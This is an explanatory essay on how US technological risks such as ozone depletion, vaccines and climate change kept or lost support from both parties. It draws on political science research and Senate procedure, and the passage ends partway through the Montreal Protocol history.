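# Technological Risks That Kept Support From Both US Parties, and Whether AI Can

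## What does it mean for a risk to stay bipartisan?

A technological risk is a possible harm from making, using or depending on a technology. Two examples are the thinning of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and the possibility that older software would fail in the year 2000 because it stored years as two digits. In the United States, some technological risks have drawn support for action from both Republicans and Democrats, while others, climate change above all, have come to divide them. Both parties have at some point backed action on ozone depletion, acid rain, the Year 2000 computer problem, genetic discrimination, opioids, children's safety online, nuclear power and cybersecurity, though not always for long. Artificial intelligence is a newer risk, and it is not yet clear whether it will divide the parties.

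Politicians use "bipartisan" both for a bill with one sponsor from the other party and for a bill that nobody opposes. A more useful definition for comparing cases is that a risk stays bipartisan when substantial shares of both parties keep supporting a policy proposed to address it as elections change who holds power. A single vote with support from both parties is not enough to show this.

### Sorting, polarization and party cues

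Polarization also has several meanings. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides *Partisanship and American Political Divide* list sharper disagreement on issues, stronger party identity, harsher campaign language and more confrontational politics. In public opinion research, the word usually means that people move from the middle to the extremes. Partisan sorting is a different process, in which people's views on an issue come to match their party's.

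In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, the political scientist Fiorina distinguishes sorting from polarization with an imaginary electorate of 300. It starts with 100 Democrats (70 liberals and 30 conservatives), 100 moderate independents, and 100 Republicans (30 liberals and 70 conservatives). Under pure sorting, the conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans switch parties and the moderates stay where they are. The electorate has as many liberals, moderates and conservatives as before, but party now predicts ideology perfectly. Under pure polarization, the moderates disappear and each party grows to 150 members. The Democrats have 105 liberals and 45 conservatives, and the Republicans have the reverse, so each party is as mixed as it was at the start.

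Fiorina holds that the American public has sorted without polarizing much. Abramowitz (2013), in *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?*, replied that this is far from the consensus view and that several scholars have documented polarization among ordinary voters. Mason (2015) wrote that scholars could not agree on whether polarization exists, but argued that sorting has either way increased social polarization, roughly the hostility between the parties' supporters.

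For a single hazard, the dispute matters less than one might expect, because sorting alone can make an issue partisan. Fiorina's example is abortion. Since 1972 the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, has asked whether abortion should be legal in each of six circumstances. On average the public accepts about four of the six, and that average barely moved in four decades. But Republicans and Democrats began to separate after 1992, nearly twenty years after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*. Delegates to the parties' conventions had diverged before that decision. In the 1980s party still made little difference to the public's views on abortion, but anyone who expected that to last would have been wrong.

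Voters learn where their party stands from party cues, which are signals from its leaders about what position to take. Levendusky (2010), in *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters*, tested how much the clarity of these cues matters. In a 2007 survey experiment, 1,763 party supporters gave opinions on five obscure questions, such as whether air traffic controllers should remain federal employees. One group saw members of Congress spread out, with the parties overlapping, another saw two distinct and internally united parties, and a control group saw no positions. Supporters who saw the divided Congress were four to five percent more likely to follow their party's cue than those who saw the overlapping one. The effect is small, but Levendusky deliberately made the difference between the two versions slight. He chose obscure questions partly because they resemble new issues, on which voters do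 not yet know where the parties stand. Agreement among voters on such an issue may mean only that no clear cue has reached them.

Voters also may not form their views on each issue separately. In *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) find that partisans have moved apart across whole policy domains, with the two parties moving at different times. A new hazard could therefore take on a partisan meaning from the policy domain people associate it with.

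Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Democrats have usually had the advantage on the environment, and Republicans on national security. A party can own an issue even without any disagreement over policy, since voters in both parties may want the same remedy and still trust one party more to deliver it. Several rival theories address the separate question of why leaders send opposing cues on some issues but not others.

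### Agreement about what?

People who say that "both parties agree" about a hazard may mean that both accept that it exists, that both want government to act, or that both support the same remedy. Parties can easily agree on one of these and disagree on another. Suppose chemists find that a common solvent poisons groundwater. Two senators may both accept the finding, but one may oppose government action because he

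 expects manufacturers to withdraw the solvent on their own or thinks courts can award damages. Two others may both want a federal law but disagree about whether it should ban the solvent or tax it, or whether it should override stricter state laws, which lawyers call preemption.

Surveys and votes measure different kinds of agreement. Survey answers about whether people worry about the solvent show whether they believe in the hazard, while answers about whether government should do more show whether they want action. A vote in Congress is on a particular bill, so it is evidence about support for a remedy. A party-line vote therefore does not show that one party denies the hazard, and equal worry among Republican and Democratic voters does not show that any bill could pass.

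### Votes, sponsors and surveys

Recorded votes are the most exact of the measures because the clerk lists how each member voted. The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who cast a given vote or take a given position. In a hypothetical chamber with 50 members from each party, if a bill passes 88–12 with votes from all 50 members of one party and 38 of the other, the shares are 100 percent and 76 percent, so the gap is 24 points. If another bill passes 52–48 with 50 votes from one party and 2 from the other, the shares are 100 percent and 4 percent, so the gap is 96 points.

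The total alone does not fix the gap, as a few more invented votes in the same chamber show:

| Tally | Yes votes, first party | Yes votes, second party | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88–12 | 50 | 38 | 24 points |
| 88–12 | 44 | 44 | 0 points |
| 60–40 | 50 | 10 | 80 points |
| 52–48 | 50 | 2 | 96 points |
| 52–48 | 26 | 26 | 0 points |
| 10–90 | 5 | 5 | 0 points |

In an evenly split chamber, the largest possible gap on a bill that passes is twice the number of "no" votes. The gap must therefore be small when the vote is lopsided, but it can be almost any size when the vote is close. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that both parties support a bill. In the last row, the parties agree completely on rejecting it.

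Sponsorship is the second kind of evidence. A member introduces a bill and others add their names as cosponsors. The Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2026, which would keep Congress in Washington whenever government funding lapses, is a typical case. Its lead sponsors are Republican James Lankford and Democrat Maggie Hassan, according to the Office of Senator Mike Crapo's *Crapo, Lankford, Hassan Team Up to End Government Shutdowns*. KSL's *Bipartisan lawmakers want to restrict travel out of DC during government shutdowns* reported that at least 21 senators from both parties had signed on. Such lists are useful because they exist even for bills that never get a vote. But sponsors select themselves, signing requires little of them, and a list of 21 names doesn't show what the other 79 senators think.

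How many supporters a measure needs from each party to count as bipartisan is a matter of choice. According to the Office of Senator Curtis, one fiscal commission bill would require approval from a majority of 12 elected members, including at least two from each party. Under that rule, two members could provide their party's required support even if all its other members objected.

Surveys measure public opinion directly, while votes and sponsor lists reflect it only indirectly. But an overall survey figure, like a raw tally, can hide a gap between the parties. If the parties are of equal size and 70 percent of partisans support a rule, support could be 70 percent in each party, or 95 percent in one and 45 percent in the other. Analysts also have to decide how to classify independents. By Fiorina's account, as much as 40 percent of the electorate claims no party, though many of these people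 lean toward one. Levendusky counted leaners as partisans and left out pure independents. Another analyst could reasonably classify them differently and get a different gap from the same interviews.

### Why most laws need votes from both parties

A united majority can pass nearly anything in the House of Representatives. In the Senate, a simple majority has no motion to end debate on a bill and force a vote, so opponents can keep the bill from ever reaching one, a tactic known as the filibuster. Senators can overcome a filibuster through cloture, a vote to limit debate. *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, a report by Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, describes the steps. Sixteen senators present a motion, the Senate normally waits until the second day of session after that, and then three-fifths of all senators, usually 60 of 100, must vote for it. Even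 if the vote succeeds, consideration can continue for up to 30 more hours. Opponents can filibuster most bills twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

Until 1975, the threshold for cloture was higher, at two-thirds of the senators present and voting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changing the Senate Cloture Rule at the Start of a New Congress* (2016).

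One party rarely holds 60 Senate seats (Phillips, 2026, *The debate over ending the filibuster in the Senate*). Republicans had 53 in July 2026. Democrats won the Senate that November and will hold 56 seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009, but they too will need some Republican support for most legislation (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). Exceptions include budget reconciliation bills, which deal with spending and taxes under strict limits and can pass with 51 votes, and nominations, which no longer need 60 (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*). But a rule on the safety of a technology would seldom fit into a budget bill. President Trump also keeps the veto until January 2029, and overriding it takes two-thirds of both chambers.

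The 60-vote threshold requires some cross-party support, but not much. In the incoming Senate, 56 Democrats and 4 Republicans could end debate on a bill that the other 40 Republicans oppose. The party gap on that vote would be 91 points. Supporters could truthfully call the law bipartisan even though nine in ten Republican senators had voted against ending debate.

Senators Steve Daines, a Republican, and Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, have proposed rewarding broader agreement by letting bipartisan bills that have cleared committee pass by simple majority, according to *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to "Save the Senate"* (Krakoff, 2026), a press release from Merkley's office. Roll Call's *'Save the Senate'?* (2026) reports that this faster route is for "robustly bipartisan" bills and describes the plan as unlikely to succeed soon. The plan needs 67 votes, by Mesa's count.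 For now, the 60-vote rule stands. On December 1, 2026, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over a challenger who wanted to end the filibuster.

### What a tally leaves out

The average gap between the parties on recorded votes leaves out bills that leaders keep from a vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate majority leader, who sets the agenda, may decide not to call up a bill when a filibuster is threatened. A risk that deadlocks the parties may therefore produce no roll-call votes. Leaders can also hold back a bill that would pass easily, perhaps because it divides their own party or would give the other party a success.

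Many measures pass without a recorded vote, so there is no party gap to measure. Under unanimous consent, the Senate adopts a measure if no senator objects. The Senate Daily Press Gallery (2026) lists several resolutions adopted this way on a single day in May. Senators may stay silent because they approve, are indifferent or have made a bargain over something else, though for a bill with real costs, their silence at least shows that nobody cared enough to stop it. Recorded votes can also be incomplete. The Senate's 83–0 vote for the ozone treaty doesn't include 17 of its 100 members.

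The Senate's 99–0 vote on S.Res.526, a resolution to withhold senators' pay during government shutdowns, shows that a unanimous vote can mean little. The vote, held on May 13, 2026, was a procedural one to end debate on whether to take up the resolution (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2026). The Senate adopted the resolution the next day by voice vote, which leaves no tally or record of how each senator voted (LegiPlex, 2026). The resolution penalizes senators for a shutdown without settling any of the spending disputes that cause one.

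An analyst who looks only at the final vote on a bill can also miss earlier fights between the parties. Suppose members of the invented chamber reject six amendments by 52–48, each time almost entirely along party lines, and then pass the bill 88–12. The gap between the parties is 96 points on every amendment and 24 on the final vote. Members who lost on the amendments may still vote for the bill because they think a flawed bill is better than none, or because they don't want to explain to voters why they opposed a popular cause.

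Sometimes the amendments never get a vote either. A majority leader can "fill the amendment tree" by offering amendments in every available slot, so that nobody else can offer one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Senate Rules Reform Package* (2026) treats this exclusion as a central grievance of the minority. Republican leader John Thune did this on a temporary spending bill just after the Senate had agreed by voice vote to take it up, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery. Individual senators can also block votes. In November 2026 Merkley annoyed fellow Democrats by blocking a vote on an amendment to a bipartisan permitting bill that the Senate then passed, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Merkley Irks Colleagues Amid Push to Change Rules* (2026).

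Wide support for a weak measure does not show agreement on a strong one, though reading it that way is perhaps the most common mistake. A bill that orders a study will usually attract more votes than a bill that bans a product. The Congressional Research Service notes that the prospect of a filibuster can also persuade a bill's supporters to accept changes they dislike. The final vote may therefore be broad because of what the sponsors gave up. To judge that, one has to read the bill and see who must change their behavior, how much it would cost them, and what happens if they refuse.

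### The danger of studying only successes

Explaining why some hazards kept support from both parties requires comparing them with hazards that did not, because a condition shared by every success may be just as common among the failures.

Suppose eight hazards stayed bipartisan, 32 others divided the parties, and the public could easily picture the victims of all eight. If the public could also easily picture the victims of the other 32, visible victims don't explain why the eight stayed bipartisan, because all 40 hazards had them. If only 4 of the 32 had visible victims, such victims look important, because 8 of the 12 hazards with them stayed bipartisan and none of the 28 without them did. The eight bipartisan hazards are the same in both cases, so we can tell the cases apart only by looking at the hazards that divided the parties.

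Nobody has an agreed list of all the technological hazards that might have become partisan, so real comparisons will be rough. Climate change is the obvious example of a risk that did, but it differs in many ways from most of the risks that kept bipartisan support, including the cost of the remedy and the number of industries that would bear it. Changes within a single case can be more informative, because the technology stays roughly the same while the politics around it changes, which leaves fewer rival explanations to rule out. Nuclear power, for example, lost support in one party and later regained it, and children's online safety bills have won wide votes without becoming law.

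## Why do issues divide the parties, and when do they not?

Political scientists disagree about who first causes an issue to divide the parties. Some point to politicians looking for votes, others to organized groups, and others to voters whose opinions already fit together before any party raises the issue. The answer affects where to look for early signs that a new hazard will divide the parties.

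### Politicians looking for an advantage

Edward Carmines and James Stimson gave the best-known account of why issues divide the parties in *Issue Evolution* (1989), a book about how race came to divide Republicans and Democrats. Jochim (2012), in *The Making of Partisan Issues*, describes their model as largely driven by elites. Politicians who want more votes try out a new position, activists and journalists spread the news, and voters notice that the parties now differ. Some voters then change parties. Carmines and Stimson thought most issues never get this far. In their view, an issue stays bipartisan when no ambitious politician expects to gain by breaking with the other party, or when those who do so lose.

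Frances Lee argued in *Beyond Ideology* (2009) that parties can fight without disagreeing about policy. She studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found party conflict even on subjects with no obvious left or right position, such as space exploration. She explained that only one party can control the White House or a chamber of Congress at a time. If a president's program succeeds, the president's party gets the credit, so the other party has a reason to resist even a program it might have proposed itself. Lee found that the parties divided more on subjects the president had taken up. Advocates of action on a hazard usually want a president's backing, but by her account that backing can create opposition.

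But most laws still pass with votes from both parties. James Curry and Frances Lee, in *Non-Party Government* (2019), examined the votes on every law enacted from 1973 to 2016. Recent laws, including landmark ones, had nearly as much bipartisan support as those of the 1970s. When majority parties got their priorities enacted, they usually had most of the minority party with them in at least one chamber. This is compatible with Lee's earlier work because roll calls also include procedural votes, amendments and bills that die in the other chamber, and a bill that only one party likes seldom gets 60 votes in the Senate. Curry and Lee's finding covers only bills that became law, so it doesn't show how many hazards never led to one.

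### Eighteen issues in the House

Jochim sorted House roll-call votes from 1975 to 2004 into 18 subjects, calculated the party gap on each vote, and averaged the gaps by subject and year. Economics, labor and civil rights were the most partisan, with gaps two to three times as large as those on the least partisan subjects. Agriculture had the smallest gap, followed by foreign affairs, foreign trade, transportation and the environment. Agriculture, foreign affairs and public lands together made up almost a quarter of the votes, while economics, social welfare and health care made up 16 percent.

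The environment's low ranking is misleading because it comes from a thirty-year average, which can hide an issue on which the parties are still moving apart. The environment's gap was growing by about 1.75 points a year, faster than that of any subject except civil rights and health care. The gap on energy had no clear trend, and the gaps on several other subjects rose and fell. If the parties had simply become more ideological, the gaps would probably have widened more evenly. Jochim also checked whether changes in the mix of procedural and amendment votes could explain the differences, and found no consistent link.

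Her own explanation is that party division depends on how much attention the public is paying. When few people care about an issue, politicians listen mainly to organized groups. If all the active groups want the same thing, both parties court them and have no reason to disagree. If rival groups mobilize, each party can gain allies by taking a side.

Jochim tested this part of the theory on agriculture, energy, transportation and public lands, using data on 3,489 witnesses at a sample of 340 House hearings from 1988 to 2004. Business supplied 62 percent of the witnesses on agriculture, while environmental, consumer and labor groups supplied 6 percent. On public lands, those groups slightly outnumbered business. The party gap averaged 31 points on agriculture and 40 on public lands, and the other two subjects fell in between. Within each subject, the gap also tended to be wider in years when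 more rivals of business testified. But committees choose their witnesses, so disagreement between the parties may be a cause of rival groups testifying as well as a result of it. The parties' agreement on agriculture was also mostly about helping an industry, which is weak evidence that they would agree to restrain one.

Jochim argues that when many people care about an issue, politicians worry more about voters, and the party with the worse reputation on it has to compromise. Her main example is education. In 1995 congressional Republicans wanted to abolish the federal Department of Education. By 1998 only 26 percent of the public thought Republicans would handle education better, while 46 percent thought Democrats would, and by the 2000 election education was the top issue. President George W. Bush and congressional Republicans then joined Democrats in passing the No Child Left Behind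 Act, which greatly expanded the federal role in schools. By 2002 the Democratic advantage had shrunk from 20 points to 3.

To test this more generally, Jochim used 452 polls on six issues from 1980 to 2004. Let *A* be the percentage of Americans who name an issue as the country's most important problem, and let *D* be the difference, in percentage points, between the shares who trust each party more on it. Controlling for other influences, she estimates that these two variables contribute the following to the party gap:

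0.41*A* + 0.24*D* − 0.03*AD*

Her argument depends on the last term. An extra point of *D* changes the gap by 0.24 − 0.03*A*, which becomes negative once more than 8 percent of the public names the issue. So a bad reputation pushes a party toward compromise only when enough people are paying attention to the issue. The direction of the effect fits the theory, but its size is doubtful. Jochim reports that when a quarter of the public names an issue, an 8-point rise in *D* narrows the gap by nearly 30 points, but her printed coefficients imply only about 4.

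### When party cues work

Votes in Congress don't show how the parties' supporters among the public take sides. Levendusky's experiment showed that clearer cues about where the parties stand make people somewhat more likely to follow their own party, but it didn't settle whether a good argument can compete with those cues.

In 2013, James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested how division between the parties affects people's response to arguments about oil drilling and immigration. They gave people stronger and weaker arguments and varied whether the parties appeared close together or far apart. People moved toward the side with the stronger argument when the parties appeared close. When the parties appeared far apart, people followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and they were more confident in the opinions they formed.

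In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders extended the comparison to nine foreign-policy issues in a 2012 survey of about 2,000 people. For each issue, a control group read only a short description. Three other groups also read an expert recommendation, which was the same for all three but attributed to experts with no stated party in one group, Democratic experts in another and Republican experts in the third.

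The source of the advice hardly mattered on issues where the public disagreed with the experts but the parties' supporters did not differ much. For example, experts advised against retaliating against China for manipulating its currency, but 68 percent of Republicans in the control group wanted to retaliate. That share fell by 21 points when the advice came from experts with no party label, by 24 points when it came from Democrats and by 25 points when it came from Republicans.

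By contrast, the parties were split on cap and trade, a system that limits total emissions and lets firms trade permits to emit. It began as a Republican idea, but by 2012 it was supported by 58 percent of Democrats in the control group and only 18 percent of Republicans. Endorsements from experts with no party label changed almost nobody's view. An endorsement from Republican experts raised support among Republicans by 11 points and lowered it among Democrats by 11, even though it meant the other side agreed with them.

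The same survey suggests that how far the parties divide depends on the remedy as well as the hazard. In the control group, majorities of both Democrats (78 percent) and Republicans (52 percent) favored investing in technology to make the military less dependent on fossil fuels. The party gap was 26 points, compared with 40 for cap and trade.

Guisinger and Saunders did not control which issues were already partisan, so something else about cap and trade could explain the result. Their theory also fit the results on military intervention in Syria less well. Supporters of the two parties held similar views on it, but expert advice did little to change them. The researchers suspect that both sides were tired of war.

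However, party cues don't always have much effect. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte 2025) tested cues taken from real news in a survey experiment and found that they barely changed most people's policy views. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler 2017) found that what conservatives heard from political leaders explained much of their doubt about global warming, but that their doubts about evolution were unrelated to how much political news they took in. People seem to follow cues more readily on subjects where they have no older commitment, such as a religious one, and most new technologies are subjects of this kind.

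### When voters line up first

Neil O'Brian, a political scientist at the University of Oregon, disputes the idea that voters always follow the parties. In an interview with the Niskanen Center about his book *Roots of Polarization*, he said he had searched polls going back to the 1930s and 1940s. He found that people with conservative views on race already tended to have conservative views on abortion and gun control, decades before the parties took clear positions on either. When the parties divided over civil rights in the 1960s, white Southerners who moved toward the Republicans brought those other opinions with them.

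Politicians then learned what their new voters thought. In the 1976 Republican primaries, Ronald Reagan won over racially conservative voters with conservative positions on abortion and the Equal Rights Amendment, and President Gerald Ford moved right to hold him off. The two parties' platforms that year were the first to mention abortion, and they differed only slightly on it. Activists had a limited choice of party. Some leaders of the religious right would have preferred to join the Democrats, whom they considered better organized.

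O'Brian accepts that party leaders shape opinion once the parties have settled their positions, but his claim is about the earlier period, when politicians are still guessing what will win votes. Carmines and Stimson's model could therefore describe a later stage of the same process. If opinions about a new hazard already go along with opinions on race, religion or the size of government, voters may be divided in a way that a politician can use to split the parties. Otherwise, the parties have more freedom to choose their positions.

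### Two vaccines

The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines both protect against sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer, and federal health officials recommended both for universal use. But hepatitis B vaccination became a routine requirement with little controversy, while HPV vaccination set off a political fight.

Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, attribute the difference to how each vaccine reached the states. Public health administrators normally add vaccines to the required list, and most states added hepatitis B that way. For the HPV vaccine, the manufacturer, Merck, instead campaigned nationally for state legislatures to pass mandates. Merck was trying to secure its position as a supplier, according to *Key Insight* from the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group that Kahan leads. The campaign turned a medical decision into a vote on whether the state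 should require adolescent girls to have a vaccine against a sexually transmitted disease. News coverage then featured experts whom viewers could easily identify with opposing cultural groups.

Kahan's *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* reports that the dispute blocked legislative mandates in every state but one. In experiments, people tended to believe claims about the vaccine's risks and benefits that suited their cultural outlook, and they split further when news reports or the appearance of fictional advocates suggested a conflict between groups. About ten years after the fight, the Cultural Cognition Project found that stigma still discouraged states from requiring the vaccine and parents from accepting it.

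The comparison is good evidence that the route to a decision matters, but the two cases differ in other ways. States came to require the hepatitis B vaccine mainly for infants, and parents don't usually connect a vaccine for a baby with sex. The HPV vaccine might therefore have caused a political fight even if it had been introduced quietly. Leaving a decision to experts also keeps it out of politics only as long as politicians don't interfere with the experts. In December 2025, a federal advisory committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B dose at birth for every newborn, after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had replaced the committee's members.

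The case also suggests that industry support can hurt. Merck stood to gain from the mandates, and its lobbying for them helped cause the trouble.

### How climate opinion sorted

Climate change is the clearest example of a hazard that at first concerned both parties about equally and later divided them. About thirty years ago, Republicans and Democrats showed similar interest in it, according to *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023). Since 2001, Gallup polls have shown a growing gap between the parties on whether warming is happening, what causes it and how soon it will be a threat. Democrats became more worried and Republicans less, so the national average hardly changed.

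Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, looked for the cause in news coverage. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used software to track party leaders' messages in the news over the same period. They found that changes in skepticism, including among Republicans, were more strongly associated with messages from Democrats than with messages from Republicans. They interpret this as a backlash, in which Republicans moved away from the issue because they saw Democrats championing it. Other events of those years could have influenced both the coverage and the polls, so they also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, which they present as further evidence that the messages had an effect.

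Egan and Mullin put more weight on interests and remedies. Many Republican voters work in carbon-intensive industries or live in places that rely on them. The usual proposals, taxes and regulation, already divided Americans by ideology, and fossil fuel companies spent decades working with the conservative movement against them. But fossil fuel jobs and dislike of regulation both existed when the parties' supporters were about equally concerned, so they alone cannot explain why the gap opened when it did. They help explain why Republican leaders had reason to object once serious remedies were proposed, and why their voters were willing to listen.

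The parties agree more easily on some responses to a hazard than on others. Egan and Mullin note that opinion on spending to prevent disaster damage is less partisan than opinion on other climate policies, and that Republican counties face higher risks of flood and fire. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, committed billions of dollars to wetlands and flood protection while blocking measures to cut emissions and avoiding the words "climate change."

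### Does low attention protect bipartisan work?

In a 2021 essay, Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias used "Secret Congress" to describe the idea that Congress cooperates best when the public isn't paying attention. On an obscure bill, members can bargain without their supporters treating a concession as a defeat. Once a bill becomes well known, each party has to consider who will get the credit. Lee's findings on presidents support this argument, and so does the history of the HPV vaccine.

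Jochim's results are more mixed. She estimates that each additional percentage point of public attention changes the party gap by 0.41 − 0.03*D*, where *D* is one party's lead over the other, in percentage points, in public trust on the issue. If the public trusts both parties equally, more attention widens the gap, as Bazelon and Yglesias would expect. If one party leads by more than about 14 points, more attention narrows it. The average lead was 8 points on crime, 11 on economics and 23 on the environment, so more attention should divide the parties on crime and unite them on the environment. The 14-point threshold is rough because it comes from rounded coefficients and only 89 observations. Jochim also found no significant effect of presidential attention in the House, whereas Lee had found one in the Senate.

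Low public attention doesn't guarantee agreement either. In the polls Jochim used, public lands never registered as the country's most important problem between 1988 and 2004. Yet the party gap on public lands averaged 42 points from 1988 to 1996, when environmental groups were fighting timber and grazing interests.

Reporters like conflict, so a bill may get little attention because the parties agree on it, rather than the reverse. The HPV case is stronger evidence than a list of laws that passed with little attention, because Merck chose the more public route before the fight began. Low attention probably helps when no organized group opposes the remedy and neither party fears blame for inaction. When a party does fear blame, publicity may get a bill passed.

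### Seven conditions

These findings suggest seven conditions that might help a risk keep support in both parties. They are hypotheses, and they overlap. For instance, firms are more likely to accept a remedy if it is cheap.

1. **The remedy is cheap relative to the harm.** High costs give someone a reason to organize against a remedy, and Jochim's work suggests that organized conflict draws the parties in. Climate policy threatened jobs and regions on which many Republican voters depend. The ozone treaty, by contrast, looked like a bargain for the United States, while the later Kyoto climate treaty looked expensive.

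2. **The main firms accept the remedy or gain from it.** Fossil fuel companies helped to harden Republican opposition on climate. Merck's campaign shows that a firm's support can backfire if people see the firm as the one pushing the law.

3. **The victims have the sympathy of both parties' voters.** The evidence so far is thinnest here. It follows mainly from O'Brian's finding that opinions on cultural questions come in clusters. If one party's voters blame the victims for their behavior, or think that protecting them encourages it, the hazard can join an existing cultural dispute. Some opponents of the HPV vaccine feared that it would encourage unsafe sex.

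4. **Neither party is committed against the type of remedy.** Republicans were far more willing to support military fuel technology than cap and trade, and flood protection than limits on emissions.

5. **Neither party owns the issue.** Lee's argument implies that a party has little reason to help its rival succeed on the rival's best issue, and Merkley and Stecula's backlash points the same way. Jochim's results cut against this condition when attention is high, because a party with a poor reputation may then compromise to repair it. On the environment, where Democrats had a large advantage, the public rarely paid enough attention for that pressure to build.

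6. **Public attention is low enough for experts and committees to settle the terms.** The two vaccines support this condition, while education reform and public lands are exceptions to it.

7. **A leader of the party likelier to object supports action.** Bush's support for No Child Left Behind made it easier for Republicans to accept a larger federal role in schools. Guisinger and Saunders's result on cap and trade suggests that timing matters, because once an issue has divided the parties, an endorsement from one side can cost as much support on the other as it gains.

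## Why did the Reagan administration back the ozone treaty?

Ronald Reagan campaigned against environmental regulation in 1980. But in 1987 he approved the American position for the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve production of the main chemicals that destroy ozone, and the Senate ratified it unanimously the next year. The dispute over the treaty was mainly among Reagan's own officials, not between the parties, and historians still differ over what settled it.

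### From spray cans to the ozone hole

General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s as refrigerants that were neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans, and to clean electronics. CFCs are very stable, which made them safe to handle but slow to break down. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere.

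In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. Because the reaction does not use up the chlorine, a single atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and cataracts. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* cites a 1971 estimate that losing 1 percent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

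The United States then accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use, and the chemical company DuPont owned more than half of American production capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont helped pay for research, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health. Its customers moved faster, and in 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Others followed, and Americans cut their purchases of aerosols by more than half. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger the public. The next year the EPA banned CFCs in nonessential sprays.

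The ban had little effect on consumers because they could easily do without spray cans or buy ones with a different propellant. But two of its other effects became important ten years later. The ban left DuPont with idle factories and thin profits, and it put American producers under rules that their European competitors did not face.

In 1980 EPA proposed extending the rules to other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped found a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. Pressure for new rules was weak. The public had lost interest after the aerosol ban, the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and the new Reagan administration did not want to regulate. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. In 1982 members of the American delegation to international ozone talks indicated that they would not have banned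 aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then.

American policy changed in 1983, after William Ruckelshaus replaced Anne Gorsuch, an opponent of regulation, as head of the EPA. The United States began asking other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would cost Americans almost nothing. The European Community, whose producers had overtaken the Americans, refused. In March 1985 the two sides agreed in Vienna on a convention that promoted research but set no limits on any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. Forecasters had expected a slow decline, and nobody could yet explain this "hole."

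### The fight in Reagan's cabinet

By the time serious negotiations began in December 1986, the State Department had proposed a freeze on CFCs, followed by cuts that would eventually eliminate most of them. Opponents of the proposal organized inside the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet group under Attorney General Edwin Meese. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led them, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified records. He had allies in the Commerce and Agriculture departments, the White House science office and the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews the cost of regulations. Secretary of State George Shultz and EPA administrator Lee Thomas led the supporters.

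Hodel's objections were mostly practical, as *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) summarizes them. Some countries that made CFCs might stay out of the treaty, and their growing output could cancel everyone else's cuts. Substitutes might be expensive or unsafe. Hodel also wanted all countries to bear the same burden and wanted to delay controls until scientists agreed. In February 1987, Paul Gigot, a White House fellow working for the council, raised a more political objection, warning that the administration could end up as an ally of Germany's Green Party.

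Shultz wrote to Meese that a retreat would damage American credibility, and asked him to take the matter to the president without delay. Meese replied that he wanted to hear from the rest of the cabinet. In June the Domestic Policy Council finally sent Reagan a list of options showing which agencies supported each one. These were the main differences over the cuts:

| Proposal | State and EPA | Interior | Reagan's choice |
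|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze CFCs at 1986 levels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cut by 20 percent | Automatic, unless two-thirds of member countries vote to stop it | Only if a majority of member countries vote for it | Automatic |
| Cut by a further 30 percent | Automatic, on the same terms | Do not schedule it yet | Automatic |
| Give the US credit for its 1978 aerosol ban | No | Yes | No |

By this point everyone on the council accepted a freeze, and most agencies accepted an automatic 20 percent cut. Only State and EPA wanted the further 30 percent cut to be automatic. Six other agencies would accept it if the member countries voted for it after reviewing the science. This difference mattered because industry could achieve a 20 percent cut with recycling and conservation, while the prospect of a 50 percent cut would push it to develop substitutes. State and EPA thought a treaty with only the smaller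 cut might be worse than none, because governments would believe they had solved the problem.

Reagan met the council on June 18 and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By June 24 he had initialed State and EPA's preferred option on every disputed question. The treaty adopted in Montreal that September largely followed the American position. It froze CFC production and then cut it in half by 1999, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and gave developing countries an extra ten years.

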